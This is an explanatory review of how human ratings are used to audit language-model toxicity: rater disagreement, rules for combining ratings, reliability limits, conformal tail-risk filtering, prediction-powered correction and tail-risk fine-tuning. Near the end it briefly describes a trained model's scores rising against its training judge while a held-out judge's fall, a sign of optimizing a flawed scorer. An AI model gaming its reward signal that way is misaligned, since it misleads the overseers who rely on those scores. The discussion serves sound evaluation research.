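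Large differences can remain within a group. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. They aimed for equal numbers of raters in each combination of age group and ethnicity. They later removed 19 raters who had worked suspiciously fast or had given every conversation the same label, though the second criterion could also exclude someone with an extreme but sincere view.

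Which group of raters agrees most can depend on how agreement is measured. In one study, Latine raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did on a measure of inter-rater reliability, but white raters agreed most when measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer.

With the remaining 104 ratings per conversation, the team could measure how much raters disagreed about a single text. If 30% of people would call a text unsafe, the standard error of the observed share is about 4.5 percentage points with 104 raters and 26 points with three. Three raters can't reliably distinguish a text that divides people from one that most people consider harmless.

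#### Members of the targeted group and outsiders

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings by members of the group that a post is about with ratings by outsiders. It collected three ratings from group members and three from outsiders for each of 6,822 posts. The posts were machine-written statements about eight groups, many with an invented conversation around them. Group members and outsiders disagreed about whether a post was toxic in 27.5% of cases.

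Much of this disagreement could come from having so few raters. Agreement within the eight groups averaged an alpha of about 0.36, and about 40% of the posts were toxic. In a simple simulation with these values (and a beta distribution for how likely people are to call each post toxic), two sets of three raters from the same population disagreed on roughly 23% of posts. The total disagreement of 27.5% is therefore weak evidence of a difference between members and outsiders.

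Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated posts about Asian people as less toxic. For posts about Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims, their errors were more evenly split between too high and too low. Applying the same correction to all outsiders' ratings would therefore make the results worse for some groups.

Kumar and colleagues found that LGBTQ+ people call more comments toxic, but they studied a broad mix of online comments. Suvarna and colleagues studied posts about the raters' own group and asked whether the posts would be toxic to that group. The two findings could both be true, because LGBTQ+ raters may be more sensitive to abuse in general and also better at recognising when a remark about LGBTQ+ people is harmless.

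This matters for the DeepMind study, in which many false positives mentioned gay people. Welbl and colleagues don't break down the ratings by the raters' identity. If most raters were not LGBTQ+, the ModelCitizens results suggest that LGBTQ+ raters would have called even fewer of these texts toxic, which would strengthen the false-positive finding. For texts about Asian people, Asian raters could instead have called more of them toxic than other raters did.

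### How the rule for combining ratings changes the result

Auditors can average the ratings of a text, take the majority verdict or call the text toxic if any rater does. Suppose that each rater independently calls a certain text toxic with a probability of 0.3. The average rating is then 0.30. A majority of three raters calls the text toxic with a probability of

$$3\times 0.3^2\times 0.7+0.3^3=0.216$$

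and at least one does so with a probability of 1 − 0.7³, or 0.657. For other texts, the results are:

| Chance that one rater says "toxic" | Majority of three | At least one of three | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 14% | 23% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 27% | 41% |
| 30% | 22% | 66% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% |
| 70% | 78% | 97% | 99.8% |

The expected average rating of a text stays the same however many people rate it. But under the any-rater rule, which counts a text as toxic if at least one rater calls it toxic, adding raters makes a text more likely to count as toxic. Auditors therefore can't use this rule to compare two models fairly if one model's outputs received more ratings per text.

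In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, the median rating was "not at all toxic" for 53% of comments, but all five raters agreed on this for only 28% of those comments. So 47% of all comments counted as at least slightly toxic by the median, compared with 85% if one rater's judgment was enough to count a comment as toxic. The researchers had deliberately included many divisive comments, so the difference would be smaller in an ordinary sample. They used the median because the maximum often depended on one outlier.

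The cut-off on the rating scale also affects the result. Kumar and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic". By this standard, only about half of the comments with Perspective API scores above 0.9 were toxic (the paper gives 51%, 50% and 45% in different places). Counting "slightly toxic" as well would have raised the classifier's measured precision without changing any ratings.

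#### Are the flagged outputs still false positives?

Welbl and colleagues averaged the ratings and mentioned the any-rater rule as an alternative. After strong detoxification, continuations that scored above 0.75 had an average human rating of nearly zero, and the team concluded that most were false positives.

The average rating limits the share of texts that the other rules could count as toxic. If three people rate each text as toxic (1) or not toxic (0), a text that at least one of them calls toxic has an average rating of at least 1/3. When the average across all texts is A, the share of such texts therefore can't exceed 3A. A text that a majority calls toxic has an average rating of at least 2/3, so the share of those texts can't exceed 1.5A.

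| Average human rating | Toxic by majority | Toxic by at least one rater |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% to 7.5% | 5% to 15% |
| 0.15 | 0% to 22.5% | 15% to 45% |
| 0.30 | 0% to 45% | 30% to 90% |

If "nearly zero" means an average of 0.05, at least 85% of the high-scoring texts are false positives under any of these rules, so the finding for the most strongly detoxified models doesn't depend on averaging. For a less strongly detoxified model with an average of 0.30, most high-scoring texts would still be false positives by majority vote, but the any-rater rule could classify up to 90% of them as toxic.

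The any-rater rule can also badly inflate the estimated overall rate of harm. If each of three raters independently mistakes 1% of harmless texts for toxic, the any-rater rule labels about 3% of these texts toxic, while majority vote labels about 0.03%. When harm is rare, the texts mislabeled under the any-rater rule could easily outnumber the harmful ones.

Requiring only one vote makes more sense for finding texts that need a closer look. Ziegler and colleagues handled disagreements differently in training and testing. When labels for a training text were tied and no staff member had labelled it, they used the more injurious label, and they trained the classifier to treat "unsure" as an injury. For the test set, where a stray label would have distorted the failure rate, they had a more trusted labeller settle disagreements.

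### How unreliable ratings limit correlations

Even a perfect classifier can't correlate perfectly with ratings that contain random errors. If the scores themselves have no random error, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R},\qquad R=\frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}$$

Here r_true is the correlation with the average rating that an unlimited number of similar raters would give, and R is the reliability of the average of k ratings. The formula for R treats alpha as the reliability of a single rating, which is approximately right for yes-or-no ratings.

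With DeepMind's alpha of 0.49 and three raters per text, R is 0.74. The highest correlation any classifier could be expected to reach is therefore √0.74, or 0.86. With one rater it would be 0.70, and with ten it would be 0.95. Perspective API's correlation of 0.49 for the standard model becomes 0.57 after correction, so rater noise explains only a small part of its distance from 1. (These are rank correlations, for which the formula is only a rough guide.)

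For the model with strictly filtered training data and an output filter, the correlation was 0.17. If the true correlation were still 0.57, alpha would have to drop to about 0.03 to produce this result. That is possible in principle, if nearly all of the few "toxic" ratings are mistakes. The overall alpha of 0.48 doesn't rule this out for a single model, so auditors should report agreement for each model and score band.

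Disagreement among raters also limits how often LLM judges can agree with a human rater. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with one human rater at a time and used the other raters to identify divisive texts. On these texts, the models agreed with the single rater much less often. They also disagreed more with each other, and small prompt changes affected most models' answers more.

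The paper concludes that much of the disagreement between models and people comes from ambiguous texts or instructions rather than from errors specific to the models. This is plausible, but subtle harm can also be hard for both people and models to recognise. A fair test compares how often a judge agrees with people to how often people agree with each other on the same texts. If 70% of people call a text toxic and 30% call it harmless, a judge can agree with a randomly chosen person at most 70% of the time.

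### One agreed standard or a distribution of views?

Many decisions based on an audit need a single answer. A filter either blocks an output or lets it through, and a developer checking whether a new model is safer needs to apply the same definition to the old and new versions. A written standard also makes mistakes easier to identify, because raters can only be wrong if there is a rule to break. The high agreement in the injury study shows that a written standard can work well for a narrow question.

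Written rules do not remove all disagreement. *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in 13 language settings, gave ten people each text with the relevant rule and asked whether the text broke it. Individual answers matched the benchmark's labels 88.1% of the time for simple requests, but only 72.6% for responses written to be borderline between safe and unsafe. A language model produced the labels, so some mismatches may be its errors. But an audit of flagged outputs will contain many borderline texts, and a rule helps least with those.

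Under a majority standard, the same people can also be outvoted consistently. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority called safe. They suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to a model of the majority's judgements, so that it also flags what only one group finds harmful. This would protect minority views but would have the same drawback as the any-rater rule, because each added group can only increase the number of flags.

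Suvarna and colleagues propose a different single standard, the ratings of the targeted group. Members know more than outsiders about what hurts them, and they can recognise reclaimed language. A classifier trained on members' ratings agreed with their ratings of new posts more often than existing systems did. A classifier can therefore learn this standard, but the test can't establish that the standard is right because it used the same kind of ratings. The approach also needs an identifiable targeted group, which a threat against one person or instructions for making a weapon may not have.

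Xu and Jurgens warn that group membership is a poor guide to what an individual thinks. Kumar and colleagues tried adjusting Perspective API's threshold to match what people wanted to see. Separate thresholds for demographic groups improved accuracy by at most about 21%, while individual thresholds improved it by 86%. The 86% figure is probably too high, because the researchers appear to have chosen and tested each person's threshold on the same 20 comments. Still, it suggests that raters from the same group differ a lot.

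#### Methods that keep the disagreement

Perspectivist models learn from individual ratings instead of a single combined label. Xu and Jurgens contrast them with Dawid and Skene's 1979 approach, which estimates each rater's error rates and the most likely true label of each text. That approach works well when a true answer exists and raters sometimes miss it, but it treats raters who consistently hold a minority view as unreliable.

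Some perspectivist models process the text with one shared component and have a separate output for each rater. Others represent each rater as a list of numbers, which lets them include thousands of people who each rated only a few texts. In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model predicts how individual raters would vote, based on the text, their past ratings and their demographic traits. The user chooses the jury's composition, and the predicted votes determine the verdict.

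One objection to jury learning is that whoever chooses the jury can choose the result. Supporters can reply that in an ordinary audit, the labelling company that supplies the raters also chooses a jury, and that jury learning makes the choice visible. A more serious problem for an audit is that another classifier predicts the jurors' votes, and people would have to check that classifier too.

General language models can't easily replace a varied group of raters either. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on predicting how groups of people would answer questions from 20 datasets. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 on a scale where 100 is a perfect prediction of the distribution of answers and 0 is no better than assuming that all answers are equally common. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions when people mostly agreed but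 worsened them when opinions were divided, which is when an audit would need them most. Larger models did better, so current ones may well score higher.

Keeping the distribution of ratings for each text also requires enough ratings to measure it. Collecting 104 ratings for each of 300 texts would take 31,200 ratings, compared with 900 at three per text, and would expose far more people to abusive material. Auditors could collect three ratings for every text and add more only where the first three disagree. This would miss some divisive texts. If 70% of people would call a text harmless, three raters would all agree 37% of the time (34% that it is harmless and 3% that it is harmful).

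Auditors can combine the two approaches if they keep the individual ratings. They can choose one rule in advance for the main result and publish the number of "toxic" and "harmless" ratings for each text, so that others can apply a different rule. This adds almost no work, although publishing detailed information about raters' identities could compromise their privacy.

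## How are human ratings used to correct scores and limit tail risk?

Developers who want to limit tail risk need to know how harmful a model's worst outputs are. They usually measure this as CVaR, the average harm over the worst fraction of outputs. It is cheap to calculate from classifier scores, but the worst tenth of outputs by score may not be the worst tenth by human rating. Suppose that two models each write 20 texts and people rate the harm in each text from 0 to 1:

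| Model | Text | Classifier score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Travel tip for gay couples | 0.9 | 0 |
| A | News report that quotes a slur | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A | Mild insult | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A | 17 other texts | below 0.1 | 0 |
| B | Crude joke | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | List of obscure fish | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | Veiled threat | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B | Polite contempt for refugees | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| B | 16 other texts | below 0.1 | 0 |

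The worst tenth of each model's outputs is two texts. The CVaR is 0.85 for model A and 0.35 for model B when calculated from classifier scores, but 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B when calculated from human ratings. The classifier scores overstate A's tail risk and understate B's, so B looks safer even though it is the more harmful model.

Having people rate only the top-scored texts would correct just one of these errors. The two top-scored texts average a human rating of 0.05 for model A and 0.1 for model B. This average cannot exceed the CVaR by human rating, which is the average for the two texts people rate worst. It is therefore a lower bound on the harm in the tail, and for model B the bound is far too low to be useful.

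### Choosing a score cutoff from human ratings

Conformal tail risk control, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses human ratings to decide how strict an output filter should be. The language model itself stays the same. The method has six steps:

1. Developers draw prompts at random from the kind the system will receive and generate several responses to each.
2. People rate all of the responses, and a classifier scores them.
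3. For each possible cutoff, the developers keep only the responses that score below it.
4. For each prompt, they record the worst human rating among the responses they kept. If they kept none, the system would decline to answer, which counts as zero harm.
5. They calculate the CVaR of these worst ratings across all prompts and add a margin for sampling error.
6. Starting from the strictest cutoff, they loosen it until the result exceeds a target they chose in advance. They then use the last cutoff that passed.

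Suppose that one prompt has four responses with classifier scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 and human ratings of 0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.9. The last column of this invented example covers all prompts:

| Cutoff | Responses kept | Worst human rating for this prompt | Upper limit on CVaR, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.61 |

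With a target of 0.25, the developers would choose a cutoff of 0.4. Raising the cutoff can only add responses, so the worst rating never improves, and the developers can stop at the first cutoff that fails. Raters could therefore start with the lowest-scoring responses and skip everything above that cutoff, which would spare them much of the abusive text.

The upper limit for a cutoff λ is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha}(\lambda)+z\,\frac{\hat\sigma(\lambda)}{\sqrt n},\qquad \hat\sigma(\lambda)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{sd}\big(\max(r_i,q)\big)$$

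where n is the number of rated prompts, r_i is the worst rating kept for prompt i, and q is the level that a share 1 − α of these ratings do not exceed. For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. Dividing by α makes small tails expensive to measure. For the worst tenth and a standard deviation of 0.1, the margin is about 0.095 with 300 prompts and 0.02 with 6,000.

#### What the guarantee covers

With 95% confidence, the CVaR of human-rated harm stays at or below the target, whichever of the kept responses the system returns. This holds even if the classifier's scores match human ratings poorly. A bad classifier makes the cutoff stricter, so the system has to generate more responses or decline more often.

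The guarantee depends mainly on future prompts coming from the same distribution as the rated ones. A cutoff based on ordinary questions guarantees nothing about adversarial prompts. Developers also need new ratings if they change the model.

The main version of the method reaches the stated confidence only as the number of rated prompts grows. Chen and colleagues also give two versions that work for any sample size but are stricter. The proof for the main version assumes that ratings vary continuously, but the average of three yes-or-no ratings can take only four values.

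Rater mistakes could be a bigger problem in practice, because the method uses the worst rating for each prompt. Suppose the filter keeps 20 harmless responses per prompt, and one person rates each response and wrongly calls 1% of them toxic. About 18% of prompts then have a worst rating of 1 (toxic), so the CVaR over the worst tenth of prompts is also 1, even though no response is harmful. Averaging three independent ratings per response would lower the CVaR only to about 0.35, while taking a majority vote would lower it to about 0.06.

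#### A test without human raters

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, using Llama 2 7B to generate 40 responses to each. They filtered the responses for quality and variety, keeping at most 32 per prompt. They used 60% of the prompts to choose the cutoff and the rest to test it. All three versions kept the CVaR at or below the target.

The "human" ratings of these responses came from the toxicity classifier Detoxify, not from people, and the machine scores came from copies of Detoxify that the team had retrained on a biased selection of comments. The experiment therefore supports the mathematics but doesn't show that the method limits harm as people judge it.

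The team varied how closely the two sets of scores agreed, with rank correlations of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78. Poorer agreement increased the computation needed, because the system had to generate more responses before one passed the cutoff. If only one in 50 responses to a prompt passes, the system needs 50 attempts on average. Real raters could require much more computation, since Perspective API's correlation with human ratings was well below 0.57 for most of DeepMind's filtered models.

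Collecting the ratings would also be expensive. The 6,000 prompts used to choose the cutoff could have up to 192,000 responses, whereas people in the DeepMind study rated 300 texts per model.

#### Adjusting the cutoff as conditions change

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, removed the condition that future prompts must resemble earlier ones. Their method changes the cutoff after every round, based on the harm in that round:

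$$\ell_t=c_t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\max(R_t-c_t,\,0),\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t-\gamma\,(\ell_t-\tau)$$

R_t is the worst human rating among the responses that passed in round t, c_t is a running estimate of where the tail begins, τ is the target and γ is the step size. The toxicity experiment used α = 0.15, τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. If c_t is 0.05, a harmless round raises the cutoff by 0.0025, while a response rated 0.9 lowers it by 0.28. If c_t stayed the same, it would take more than 100 harmless rounds to reverse that drop.

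Over T rounds, the CVaR can exceed the target by at most a constant divided by √T, even if an adversary chooses the prompts. This limit applies to the whole sequence, so it does not prevent a severe output before the cutoff has adjusted. People would also have to provide ratings in every round for as long as the system adapts.

In a test on Llama 3.2-3B, the method kept the CVaR close to the target even when the responses were shifted towards more toxic ones. A fixed cutoff chosen from the first 1,000 samples was much too strict. The "human" ratings again came from Detoxify, not from people.

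### Correcting an average with a few human labels

Auditors who want to estimate how much harm a model produces can combine many machine scores with a small number of human labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method for this. For an average, the estimate is the mean machine score plus the mean gap between human labels and machine scores, as *PERRY* (2025) writes it out:

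$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(X_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-f(X_i)\big)$$

Here f(X) is the machine score, Y is the human label, N is the number of outputs with only a machine score, and n is the number with both.

Suppose a classifier flags 4.6% of 100,000 outputs. In a random sample of another 1,000, it flags 50 (5%), while people label 20 (2%) as harmful. The human rate in the sample is 3 percentage points lower than the classifier's, so the corrected estimate is 4.6% − 3% = 1.6%. This is below the 2% from the human labels alone because the classifier flagged a slightly larger share of the sample than of the 100,000 outputs.

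The correction is necessary even when there are many machine scores. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, confidence intervals based on machine predictions alone missed the true value.

#### When harm is rare

The method improves on human labels alone only if the gap Y − f varies less than Y. When labels are yes-or-no and harm is rare, the variance of Y is roughly the share of harmful outputs, and the variance of the gap is roughly the share of outputs on which the classifier and the raters disagree. If 20 of the 1,000 labelled outputs are harmful and the classifier produces 35 false positives and 5 false negatives, it disagrees with the raters on 40 outputs. Using the classifier then roughly doubles the variance and makes the interval about 1.4 times as wide as with human labels alone.

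Misses count both as harmful outputs and as disagreements between the classifier and human raters. The basic formula therefore helps only if the other harmful outputs, which are correct flags, outnumber the other disagreements, which are false positives. This requires a precision above about 50%, and precision may be far lower for a strongly detoxified model.

Auditors can reduce this problem by multiplying all machine scores by a weight. The best weight in the example is about 0.3, close to the classifier's precision, and it makes the interval about 11% narrower than using human labels alone. That is a small gain for an audit whose main expense is human labels.

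Small samples can also produce impossible estimates. Suppose that a classifier flags 1% of all outputs but 6 of the 300 (2%) in the labelled sample, and raters find no harm in any of the 300. The unweighted estimate of the harm rate is then 1% − 2% = −1%.

The confidence intervals may not be reliable either, because they assume that the estimate is approximately normally distributed. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) found that intervals based on this assumption can contain the true value less often than they should, even for a simple proportion. The exact binomial interval is wider, but it contains the true value at least as often as it should. The paper didn't study prediction-powered inference, but the same assumption is doubtful there when the sample contains only a few harmful outputs.

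*Lumen-bench* shows that a correction can depend heavily on a few labels. Its automatic judge put 8.57% of responses in a category for models whose words and actions didn't match. Human labels, weighted by the judge's categories, raised this to 12.89%, with an interval from 4.89% to 24.08%. More than half of the corrected figure comes from two texts, because they represent the judge's largest category, about 86% of responses.

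Correcting scores matters most when harmful outputs are very rare, because a judge's false positives can easily outnumber them. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge's mistakes could distort their estimates of rare harmful answers.

#### Other ways to use the labels

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a failure rate from the judge's recall and false-positive rate, and uses the data to limit the plausible values of both. In its tests, this method consistently did better than existing ones, especially when human labels were scarce, but it introduced a small bias. When harm is rare, auditors would have to check that this bias is small compared with the harm rate.

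*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares using human labels to calibrate a judge with using them to audit the outputs directly. It also divides outputs into groups by a model's stated confidence and samples at random within each group. The random sampling makes the estimate valid, so the stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it separates groups with different error rates. If people read 300 of 100,000 outputs and find them all harmless, those labels alone show only that the harm rate is at most 99.7%. If the 300 were chosen at random, the upper limit is about 1%.

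### Did people check models trained to avoid the worst outputs?

Tail-risk fine-tuning trains a model mainly on its own worst outputs. In each step of Chaudhary and colleagues' method, the model continues 128 prompts and a classifier scores the outputs. The first 30 steps use all the outputs, so that the model also learns from good ones. The method then gradually narrows the training to the worst outputs, reaching the bottom 20% in an experiment with Wikipedia comments.

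On the most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2's average non-toxicity score (higher is less toxic) was 1.66 before training, 2.56 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.83 after the risk-averse version. The tail in this test consists of difficult prompts rather than harmful outputs, so the average could still hide a rare, very toxic continuation. The classifier toxic-bert supplied both the training reward and the test scores, and the researchers state that they did no direct human experiments.

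Liu and colleagues trained a single model for many values of α, so that users can choose how cautious it should be. The main results are for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. These are its average toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts:

| Training | Worst 20% of outputs | Worst 80% of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.460 | 0.400 |
| For the worst 90% | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| For the worst 10% | 0.105 | 0.086 |
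| One model for all levels | 0.105 | 0.083 |

Training for the worst 90% and training for the worst 10% gave almost the same overall average, but scores in the worst fifth differed almost threefold. Focusing on the tail clearly helped as measured by classifier score, but toxic-bert again provided both the training reward and the test scores.

The researchers also had Gemma 4 31B compare the models' responses. It almost always preferred the adjustable model to the untrained one and rated it about equal to models trained for a single risk level. The researchers left the model trained for the worst 90% out of this comparison and reported how often each model won, so the results can't confirm the threefold difference in the tail. Liu and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work and suggest having people rate several responses per prompt and averaging the worst ratings. Selecting the worst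 ratings also selects rater mistakes, so new raters should rate those responses again.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, trained Qwen2.5-3B to have lower harm scores than a reference model across the whole range of scores, with extra weight on the tail in some versions. The harm model used in training classified 97% of responses from the CVaR version as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits only average harm.

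GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, then compared the models' answers to harmful requests from HarmBench. It preferred the CVaR version in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 24.9%, and rated the rest as ties. These figures varied by about seven percentage points between training runs, so the difference could easily be chance. The improvement is much less certain by this measure than by the scorer used in training.

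| Study | Scorer in training | Independent judge | Human ratings of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | toxic-bert | None | None |
| Liu and colleagues | toxic-bert and other reward models | Gemma 4 31B | None |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Model trained on preference data | GPT-4o-mini | None |

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses a different problem, that a model rarely produces its worst outputs during training. The method trains a separate sampler to produce low-reward outputs more often, so that the model gets more training in avoiding them. Which outputs count as bad still depends on the reward.

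Human checks are especially important for these methods because they select the texts with the worst scores. If most of a strongly detoxified model's top-scored outputs are harmless, as DeepMind's raters found, further training on them is mostly training on false positives. The model could learn to avoid friendly remarks about gay people, while the methods miss its veiled threats because they score low.

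### From an audit to a decision

There seems to be no standard rule for when an audit should stop a training run. Auditors can still distinguish several situations if people have rated both flagged and unflagged outputs:

| Human-rated harm overall | Flagged outputs | Unflagged outputs | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Many are harmful | Little harm | Continue training |
| Low and steady | Mostly harmless | Little harm | Stop training |
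| Steady or rising | Any result | Harm is rising | Return to an earlier version and replace or retrain the scorer |
| Any result | Many false positives on one topic | Any result | Correct the scorer on that topic before continuing |

In the second row, more training would lower the scores mainly by removing harmless text, and it could also damage the model, as DeepMind's strictest data filter did. A low harm rate is a reason to stop training against that scorer, but whether the model is safe enough to release depends on the upper limit for the harm rate and on how severe the remaining failures are.

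People can't rate thousands of outputs after every training step, but a held-out judge can easily monitor training. If its score falls while the training judge's score keeps rising, as in the medical experiment by Yang and colleagues, it is a good time for a human audit. The divergence alone doesn't justify replacing the training judge, because the held-out judge may be wrong, as the reference judge often was in the study by Lee and colleagues.

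The audit must also be large enough to detect a change that matters. Auditors need about 2,300 randomly chosen outputs from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 2% to 1%. Stratified sampling can reduce this number if the scores are informative. An audit of 300 outputs from each version could easily miss this drop, so finding no clear improvement is a poor reason to stop.

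If developers audit many versions and keep the one with the best result, that result will probably be too optimistic because of the optimizer's curse. They should have people rate a new sample from the chosen version before reporting its harm rate.

Developers can choose a new scorer by testing candidates on texts that people have already rated. The texts must include some that the old scorer didn't flag, and developers need to know how likely each text was to be selected so they can weight the results. Otherwise the test will contain too many of the old scorer's false positives, and a candidate that shares those mistakes will look worse than it would on ordinary outputs. If developers also train the new scorer on these ratings, they will need new ratings for the next audit.
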